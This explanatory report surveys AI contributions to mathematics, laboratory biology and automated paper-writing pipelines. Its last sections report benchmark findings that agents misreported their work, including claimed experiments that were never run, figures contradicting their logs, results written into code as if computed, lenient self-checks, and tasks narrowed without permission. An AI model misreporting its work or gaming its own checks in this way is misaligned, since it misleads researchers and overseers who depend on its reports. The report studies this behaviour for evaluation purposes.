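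Searching for faster programs can lower the best known exponent for matrix multiplication, but it cannot prove that no lower exponent is possible. The exponent measures how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. AlphaEvolve's method for 4-by-4 matrices, applied repeatedly to larger ones, gives an exponent of about 2.79, higher than the roughly 2.37 that decades of human work had reached. Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25. OpenAI had published a method that achieves this exponent in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper proved that no method can do better, although many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

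The table compares these results with the two Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November.

| Result | Part the AI played | Known human part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Found the proof and wrote the Lean version | Set easier problems, moved agents and shared ideas between groups | Lean |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Found the proof on the third day of a run | Built the system; experts later worked through the proof | Lean and experts |
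| 3SUM and shortest paths | Produced the original proof | Simplified and strengthened it | The two researchers |
| Unique Games | Invented a new code and proved the conjecture | Chose the problem; experts began to interpret the proof | Lean |
| Matrix multiplication | Found the faster method and proved the limit | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method | Lean; outside researchers for the method |
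| Riemann hypothesis | Made a crucial suggestion late in the argument | Alpöge guided the search | Several Lean checkers |

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and that OpenAI released another proof later that day. Valiant conjectured that there are no efficient formulas for the permanents of large square tables of numbers, although there are for their determinants. The permanent is like the determinant, except that every term has a plus sign. For a 2-by-2 table, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*.

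Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's proof gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, because *n*^*k* is only exp(*k* log *n*). The different bounds suggest that the companies found different arguments. If so, success on problems of this difficulty doesn't depend on one company's model or one unusually skilled user.

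### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the function is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it from there to other complex numbers. It equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the real part of every one of these points is exactly 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the standard estimate. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the error is at most about *x*^(1/2).

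AI systems approached the full result in stages. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in the attempt had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the central line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October proof then ruled out any zero with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^16, that limit is about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10^8.

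Alpöge announced the full proof on November 20, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The search began in an easier setting, then moved to another that offered a chance to combine two ideas.

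By this account, the proof was a collaboration, and probably less autonomous than the Navier–Stokes run, because Alpöge made mathematical decisions whereas OpenAI's staff mostly managed the agents. Press coverage can obscure the collaboration. The title *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) credits the proof to AI, while the article's summary credits an Anthropic employee who used an AI tool. Without the full record of prompts, it is hard to know how far Claude would have got with somebody else, or Alpöge without Claude.

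The correctness of the result is much clearer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which prove both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a version for a wider family of functions. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization had endorsed his proof of the original hypothesis by the following day. Williams reports that independent mathematicians had verified the steps with multiple proof checkers.

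### The work that remains for people

There is no readable version of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can still use the result, because many theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that condition. But they can't yet learn much from the argument or adapt it to other problems, which is often how a great proof is most useful.

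Experts can sometimes close this gap quickly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that, unlike other recent AI proofs, the October proof about the zeta function had been unpacked by human experts within two weeks. One mathematician called its implications "staggering". Leech and colleagues also found that other researchers were already building on it. Models can also help explain proofs. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of one part of the Unique Games proof, it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper.

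The success of formal proof has led to calls to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Their concern is reasonable even if every proof is correct, because later work has to use a library's definitions, and a poor definition becomes harder to change as more proofs depend on it.

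People also still choose nearly all the problems, so these proofs provide little evidence that AI systems can pick worthwhile ones. Claude's failed attempt in August is a small exception. An Anthropic employee asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it instead produced a large improvement on a related problem that the request had not mentioned. Mathematicians had been working on that problem for decades, so Claude didn't have to discover that it was important, but it did find something worth proving when it couldn't complete the assigned task.

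## What have agents found in biology and the laboratory sciences?

Unlike a formal proof, which a program can check, a claim about living cells has to be tested on living cells, and people still run most of those experiments. Agents have proposed drugs that had the intended effect on human cells in the laboratory, and GPT-5 devised a new way to join pieces of DNA. Nobody has yet shown that a drug proposed by Co-Scientist or Robin, the two best-known systems, helps patients with the disease it was meant to treat. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, has reached a Phase 3 trial, but people ran its development.

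### Why checking costs more in biology

Zitnik and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checks are almost free in mathematics and program search, while tests in biomedicine are slow, costly and only partly informative.

An evaluator that scores a program in one second can score 86,400 in a day, while one round of a relatively fast biology experiment, such as joining two pieces of DNA and counting the bacteria that take them up, takes a day or two. Each round also uses materials and staff time, so a laboratory can test only a few of the ideas that an agent could write down in an afternoon.

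A test is partly informative when it can pass a bad candidate or fail a good one. Suppose that 5% of the drugs a system proposes for a disease would help patients, and that a test on cells passes 80% of these and 20% of the rest. A drug that passes then has only a 17% chance of helping, for the same reason that an imperfect verifier accepts mostly wrong answers on hard problems. A second test of the same quality would raise the chance to 46%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Repeating the experiment on the same cells would mostly repeat the first test's mistakes, because cells in a dish have no liver, immune system or blood supply. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the drug may be useless or someone may have used the wrong dose.

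Agents in biology have to learn from results that Zitnik and colleagues describe as sparse, delayed and noisy. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several systems, but the same researchers call the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Because tests are scarce, Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses before anyone starts an experiment. Its main paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

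In Google's AI co-scientist, a scientist sets the goal and agents write hypotheses. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, one agent then criticises the hypotheses for quality, novelty and plausibility, another ranks them, and a third combines or reworks the best. A fourth collects the criticisms for the other agents to use. Google DeepMind (2026) says the system can also search the web and specialised databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins.

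The ranking uses Elo ratings, which were invented for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the standard rule gives A a predicted chance of winning of

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is

*R*_A + *K*(*S*_A − *E*_A)

where *S*_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* sets how much one result counts. Suppose A is rated 1,200, B is rated 1,400 and *K* is 32. A has a 24% chance of winning. If it wins anyway, it takes 24 points from B. If B wins, as expected, only 8 points change hands.

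A rating only ranks hypotheses against one another, because the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the top hypothesis may still be false. The *Nature* paper reports that hypotheses improved as Co-Scientist used more computing time, but that result comes from automated evaluations and partly shares this weakness.

Laboratory experiments gave a better test of Co-Scientist's proposals. The agent suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* reports that Google's researchers showed experts the 30 highest-ranked proposals. The experts chose five for laboratory tests, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, experts chose three of 15 proposals, and two of the three drugs significantly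 reduced the fibrosis without being generally toxic to cells.

Three out of five is a good result, but it can't be taken as Co-Scientist's overall success rate, because the experts left the other 25 leukaemia proposals out of these tests. The rate for all 30 could be anywhere from 10%, if the other 25 would all have failed, to 93%, if they would all have worked. Some of the credit also belongs to the experts, since picking likely winners from a list takes skill. Testing five randomly chosen proposals as well would have helped to separate the experts' contribution from Co-Scientist's.

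Killing leukaemia cells in a dish is also an early step. Many substances kill these cells at a high enough dose, although some of Co-Scientist's candidates worked at concentrations that doctors could use in patients. Nature Asia reports that the researchers want rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment before anyone considers the candidates therapies.

Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation of how microbes become resistant to antibiotics. Human researchers had already reached the same explanation and confirmed it by experiment, so the discovery was theirs. The agreement is still evidence of good reasoning, provided that no text Co-Scientist had processed revealed the answer. The drug proposals are more plausibly novel, though they are new uses for existing drugs.

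### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, uses laboratory results to plan the next experiment. Two of its components, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data, according to Clinical Laboratory International. *Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers in the same month.

Its main case is dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Cells in a layer behind the retina normally swallow debris from the light-sensing cells, and the disease damages that layer. The work went roughly as follows:

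1. Robin read the literature and proposed that helping these cells swallow more debris might treat the disease. It suggested drugs to try and an experiment to test them.
2. People ran the experiment. Finch analysed the results several times independently and reported the conclusions on which its analyses agreed.
3. One of the drugs that worked was a ROCK inhibitor, which blocks an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin proposed measuring which genes became more active in treated cells.
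4. People made the measurements. Finch found more activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export cholesterol, which suggested a possible mechanism.
5. Robin proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma. In the laboratory, ripasudil made the cells swallow more debris.

Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits Robin with all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the paper's main text. FutureHouse (2025) reports that the validation included primary human cells. These come directly from tissue and are usually a more realistic test than long-established laboratory cell lines.

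The *Nature* version makes more modest claims than the May 2025 preprint. The preprint announced "a novel treatment" for the disease, while the *Nature* abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates" and calls the approach "semi-autonomous". The later wording fits the evidence better, because swallowing more debris is a plausible benefit but nobody knows whether it would slow the loss of sight.

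FutureHouse said that, to its knowledge, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for this disease. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse also acknowledged that the idea was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the program AlphaGo's startling move against a Go champion in 2016. Some people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect, but that is a weak objection because an idea that looks obvious afterwards can still have gone untried for years.

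Robin's second candidate, KL001, is more original. It acts on the cells' daily rhythm, and FutureHouse knew of nobody who had proposed that mechanism before. But ripasudil would be much easier to take into a clinical trial because doctors already have experience with it. KL001 is an experimental drug that nobody had given to humans.

In a commentary accompanying the two *Nature* papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". That description fits the planning and interpretation, but people did the bench work. Robin came fairly close to autonomous innovation because its own proposals led from one experiment to the next. The main doubt is whether the result will prove useful.

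### Leads from data that people had already collected

Agents can search the results of past experiments without a laboratory. In March 2026, the startup PerturbAI released an atlas of what happens in the mouse brain when particular genes stop working. It covers 1,947 disease-associated genes and more than 7.7 million cells from 74 mice, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026). Scientists disrupted the genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, then measured gene activity in the cells' nuclei (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*, 2026).

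In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described work on the atlas with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a biomedical institute. In 32 minutes, 1,946 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model connected the effects of the disruptions with the scientific literature. One lead was that disrupting a gene called Dctn1 increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol. The researchers suggested that cholesterol transport might be linked to the death of brain cells, but said that experiments were needed to test this.

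The researchers estimated that a person would need months to a year to go through the same disruptions and papers one by one. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that this estimate is based on assumed reading times, not a timed comparison. Even if the estimate is right, 1,946 agents running for 32 minutes add up to as many as 1,040 hours of work, or about six months of 40-hour weeks. Much of the time saved may therefore have come from running the agents in parallel rather than from each agent working faster than a person.

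The researchers also had experts compare the many-agent reports with reports by a single agent, without telling them which was which. In 60 judgments on 20 pairs, the experts preferred the many-agent report 45 times and the single-agent report 10 times, with five ties. In the largest job, the agents together cited more than 700 sources, while the single agent cited 11. The experts did not test whether the explanations were true. Wider reading may well have produced better interpretations, but it may also just have made the reports more persuasive.

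A large atlas also contains many coincidences. Testing 1,947 disruptions against the activity of 10,000 genes involves about 19 million comparisons, so a one-in-a-million coincidence should turn up about 19 times. Statistical corrections can remove most of these, but an agent that is good at finding supporting papers could still construct a plausible explanation for one that remains.

The evaluation of OpenScientist, an open-source system for medical research, included a check for this problem. The system generated hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, progresses. Scripps AI Enablement reports that the hypotheses held up in a separate cohort of 162, and that the system correctly rejected patterns in a randomised control dataset, where any pattern would have been a coincidence. This is stronger evidence than a blind preference between reports, but it doesn't show what causes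 the patterns or whether doctors could use them.

OpenScientist also took 40 minutes to complete an Alzheimer's analysis that had taken scientists several weeks. People had specified the analysis in advance, so the result is evidence that the system can carry out a plan quickly, but it doesn't show whether the system can choose a good one. The preprint, *OpenScientist* (2026), describes the system as working "semi-autonomously" on questions that scientists define. The preprint covered four clinical case studies, and the version *Nature Medicine* published in November covered five.

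These findings range from an untested lead to effects that laboratory experiments have confirmed, but none is a confirmed treatment.

| Finding | Best evidence so far | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia (Co-Scientist) | Three of five drugs killed leukaemia cells | Animal studies and clinical trials |
| Existing drugs for liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | Two of three drugs reduced fibrosis in the laboratory | Clinical trials for this disease |
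| Ripasudil for macular degeneration (Robin) | Human retinal cells swallowed more debris | Evidence that this protects sight |
| Myeloma hypotheses (OpenScientist) | Patterns held in a second cohort | Experiments on what causes them |
| Dctn1 and cholesterol (GPT-Rosalind agents) | A pattern in existing mouse data | An experiment designed to test it |

### Experiments that GPT-5 directed

Biologists often copy a gene by joining it to a ring of DNA and putting the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, had GPT-5 improve a standard protocol for this. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the final version produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

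GPT-5 worked on the joining step over five rounds, proposing eight to ten variations in each, 44 in all. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and uploaded the results, and the best results went into the next prompt. The wording of the prompts was fixed, and people added only clarifying questions.

The best variation added two proteins. One, gp32, untangles the loose ends of the DNA, and the other, RecA, helps matching ends come together. Together, they made the joining step 2.6 times as efficient. Either protein alone made it less efficient than the standard protocol, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on the combination.

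Most of the 79-fold gain came from a simpler change rather than from the five rounds of learning from experiments. In a single round with no feedback, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways to get more DNA into the bacteria. The best was to spin the bacteria down in a centrifuge, remove half the liquid and mix them again before adding the DNA, which improved that step 36-fold. Biologists generally avoid handling these cells this way because they consider them fragile.

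Luck also affected the results of the five rounds. The scientists measured each variation only once at first, and many of the top eight had smaller effects when retested. Results for one family of variations were especially erratic, so it could advance to the next round on a single high count. The combination of gp32 and RecA, which came from the fifth round, kept its advantage when the scientists retested it.

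OpenAI knew of no earlier laboratory method that used RecA and gp32 together in this way, although biologists had studied both proteins. Other researchers had already reported a similar way of concentrating bacteria at an earlier stage. OpenAI doesn't expect the two-protein method to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of autonomous innovation in biology, because people supplied the problem and did the lab work but contributed none of the ideas. The result held up in repeated experiments, though its usefulness is modest so far.

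In a separate trial, a robot carried out one of GPT-5's first-round protocols and got a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard protocol, close to the 2.39-fold improvement that people got. But the robot's plates had about a tenth as many colonies as people's, so its results could show which protocol was better, but it did not yet do the work well.

A later project gave the bench work to robots as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, to make a protein more cheaply using material extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the reactions, Ginkgo's machines ran them, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%.

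The choice of protein made the project much easier. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because both finding a solution and verifying it are difficult. The team therefore picked a protein that glows green, so they could quickly and clearly see how much of it a reaction had made. This made the biology problem close to a program search, with brightness and cost as the score.

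Automation can make a test cheaper but not more informative. Thousands of reactions that glow green can reveal a cheap recipe for one protein, though the recipe may work less well for another. Researchers have no similar signal to show whether a drug will protect someone's sight ten years later.

### Reading results and choosing the next experiment

An agent that directs experiments has to read raw results, such as a plate of bacterial colonies, the output of an instrument or a smeared gel, in which DNA fragments should have formed neat bands by size. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks with this kind of data. OpenAI warns that benchmarks built from published figures may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory work. Researchers usually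 publish their clearest gel, so a model that reads published gels well may still struggle with the ones that went wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

Researchers also have to decide what to do next under uncertainty (OpenAI, *Introducing LifeSciBench*, 2026). In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested agents on 20 such decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to commit to a next step. Graders then applied 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

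GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were much better at understanding past experiments than at planning new ones. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required identifying something and 21% on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. The best agent passed 9% of the 70 criteria about experiment design, and no agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

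These figures probably understate the agents' judgment somewhat, because a laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one, and an agent with a good reason to choose differently would still lose points. Reilly and colleagues also work for Gamow Labs, which sells tasks like these and benefits if current models do badly on them. But biologists reviewed every task, and the large gap between interpretation and choice is harder to explain by a strict answer key alone.

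In one task, four compounds all killed cells, and one of them also set off an unusually strong early signal in a pathway called NF-κB. It was unclear whether the signal helped to kill the cells or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but wrongly ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

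They tried a similar hint on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got all four right. They ran each hinted task only once, but five successes out of five are hard to attribute to chance. Similarly, in EurekaBench, Fable 5.1 found more of the missing insight when given a description of what to look for. The agents evidently had the biological knowledge they needed.

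A short remark from an expert can be enough to improve an agent's plan, which is encouraging for scientists who work alongside agents. But whoever wrote the hints already knew which evidence mattered, so the result is less encouraging for autonomy. Zitnik and colleagues expect scientists to keep choosing the experiments while AI links each result to the hypothesis behind it. That division of labour makes sense until agents can make such choices without hints, especially when a wrong choice wastes weeks of laboratory time.

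## Can a pipeline carry research from a question to a sound paper?

Pipelines can now turn a broad topic into a complete scientific paper without anyone editing the text, and one such paper did well enough in peer review for a conference workshop to accept it. But sound papers are much rarer. In a test from October 2026, nine agents wrote 135 papers on problems set by working scientists. None met all the scientists' conditions, and most described the agent's work inaccurately.

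### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Sakana AI and its academic partners built The AI Scientist to cover the whole research process in machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe two versions. The older one modifies a working program that people supply. The newer one writes its own programs and works as follows:

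1. A model receives a broad topic and proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis, a list of experiments and the main risks.
2. The model searches a database of academic papers and drops or revises ideas that are too close to existing work.
3. Models write, run and improve the experiments in a tree search.
4. A model writes the paper from a summary of the results. It searches the literature again for works to cite, and it revises the draft after another model has compared the figures with their captions.
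5. An automated reviewer assesses the paper. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five separate reviews, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

In the tree search, each node is one attempt at an experiment, with its plan, program, results and graphs. If the program crashes, or a model that reads images finds a fault in a graph, the system marks the node as faulty, and a later attempt may repair it. A working node can become the starting point for a better version. The search first gets a simple experiment running, then tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to find out which ones matter. After each stage, a model picks the best node to start the next. In the workshop test described below, the search could try up to 57 nodes, each running for up to an hour. Producing a paper typically takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

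The automated reviewer reads only the finished paper, as human reviewers usually do, so it cannot check whether the experiments happened as described. One paper from the older version described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", a mistake a careful reader could catch. The same paper also named the wrong graphics chips, which a reader could catch only with a record of the hardware.

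### One workshop paper out of three

Yamada and colleagues tested the newer version by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' permission, to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop was about ideas that had not worked as hoped. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

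One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said it would in all likelihood have been accepted, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do whatever the outcome. The other two papers fell short. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. On average, about two of three typical workshop papers would have been accepted. But about 22% of the time, only one or none of the three would have been, so the system's papers were not clearly worse than the rest. The test is good evidence that the system can reach workshop level, but we can't infer much from it about how often the system does so.

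People also chose which papers to submit. They picked three ideas out of 161, three experimental runs out of 30 and three write-ups out of 37. One submission was the best of 24 write-ups. The team looked for ideas that suited the workshop, programs that ran and tested the stated hypothesis, and correct formatting.

Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have written the same three papers, along with many others at a greater total cost. Nobody edited the papers, but people carried out the pipeline's selection step, and the success rate for all 37 write-ups would probably have been well below one in three.

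The automated reviewer might have been able to do the selecting. With its usual instructions, which describe the standards of a top conference, it rejected all three papers. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured. This is encouraging, but choosing one of the three papers at random would have matched the human reviewers a third of the time.

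A larger comparison tested the automated reviewer on past conference papers. On papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) was 66%. At another conference, two human committees judged the same set of papers and agreed to the same degree. But the automated reviewer was much more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, while the second committee accepted 17% of those the first had rejected.

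The automated reviewer accepts 83% of good papers and 52% of bad ones. As with any imperfect verifier, these errors matter most when few candidates are good. If one in ten AI-written papers deserved acceptance, only about 15% of the papers the reviewer accepted would deserve it.

Yamada and colleagues also report that papers got better with newer models and with more computing, based on the automated reviewer's scores. The trend across 11 models is strong, although each model wrote only a few papers. To test computing's effect, the team varied the number of nodes in the last two stages of the search from 4 to 32 and compared six papers at each of four budgets, all based on the same three ideas. The reviewer scored each paper five times, giving 30 scores per budget, but repeated scores for one paper reveal little about how good the next will be.

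The direction of both trends is plausible. Papers from the newest models in the comparison, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Those models are now more than a year old, so the workshop result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Fifteen open problems from scientists

*Into the Unknown* is a benchmark in which a judge sees the records behind a paper, which peer reviewers rarely see. Welleck's team built it with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and each would deserve publication if done well. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its answer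 fails. Another is to find a faster way to reconstruct an unknown function from measurements.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and instructions stating every condition the judge would apply. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the harness could restart it to review its work and continue, for up to five rounds.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, then read the paper, code and logs and applied three checks. The integrity check tests whether the paper matches the work, for example whether each number comes from a recorded result. The completeness check tests whether the agent handed in every required file. The last check tests whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. To pass, a paper has to meet every condition in all three checks.

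No paper did. The table gives the results for each agent, with the conditions of the second and third checks together under "research conditions".

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
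| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. One paper by GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity and completeness checks but did not meet the scientist's standard.

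Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these faults. Outright cheating seems to have been rare, since only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had written them into the code.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the judge's decisions. In two typical cases, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. In a sample they checked by hand, most of the unsupported numbers were real results that belonged to a different experiment or measure. Such papers are unreliable, but most are better described as carelessly reported than as invented.

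The newer models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60% of the research conditions, Opus 5 met 67% and Opus 5.5 met 80%. The integrity score rose less steadily, but it went from 59.5% with Opus 5 to 90.4% with Opus 5.5.

### Was the test too strict?

A score of zero depends heavily on the rule that a paper must meet every condition. The judge applied about 79 conditions to each paper, by Alfaqeeh and colleagues' count. If an agent met each condition 99% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would meet all 79 in only 45% of its papers.

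Many of the failures also concerned records. The judge found that 128 of the 135 papers lacked some required file or record, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation or a separate log for each repetition. Plenty of good published papers would fail on such points, but the agents knew these requirements in advance, and the records allow someone else to check the work.

Most of the papers would still have failed with better record-keeping alone. The judge found that 83 of the 135 missed scientific targets that the scientists had set, and that 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation. Only 12 met even 90% of the conditions for success.

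The test has no human comparison, because nobody had pursued these directions before and there were no human papers on them to grade in the same way. Human papers also contain many small errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. A human team would probably fail the strict integrity check fairly often, though it is hard to believe it would fail as often as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

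The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the top contestant, which is a separate problem because language models sometimes favour text like their own. To test for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, with the same instructions and conditions. Opus 5.5 also put OpenAI's agents first, even though it was a contestant itself and favouritism towards its own maker's models should have pushed the order the other way. A simple program that traces numbers in a paper back to the agent's files, without using a language model, also gave OpenAI's two agents by far the best results. Self-preference therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking.

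The pass rate is less certain than the ranking. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, including 5 of the 6 that GPT-6 Astra had passed and 7 of the 24 it had failed. If the two judges disagreed at the same rates on all 135 papers, about 51 would pass instead of 21. This is a rough estimate from a small sample. It suggests that the count of 114 failures could be too high by dozens, although most papers would still fail.

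Welleck's text is also inconsistent about how many papers and agents the study covered. The main results cover 135 papers by nine agents, but the analyses of the agents' behaviour and running times refer in places to 105 papers, the number seven agents would have written. The description of the experiment also lists only seven agents, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The team probably added these two late and did not update every passage. This doesn't affect the headline results, but it may affect the explanation of why papers failed.

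### Why the papers fell short

To find out what had gone wrong, Welleck's team read the full records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed it had missed a requirement but did not try to fix the problem. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

A run by Claude Fable 5 illustrates the first problem. The agent planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had run, but built it from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Later reviews relied on the same check, so they also missed the omission.

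The second problem is more debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one division of the data but did worse with the full dataset and on all three additional materials. The method also missed its target for learning from few examples. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent wrote a paper that reported these limits. Reporting a failure openly is good practice, and a human team might have published at the same point. Welleck's team objects that the agent stopped pursuing the goal even though it had unlimited time to try something else.

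The team describes the 64 runs as a random sample of 105 that covers all nine agents. If the sample came only from the original seven, it leaves out two of the three best agents, and lenient checking may be less common among them than the sample's rate of 58 in 64.

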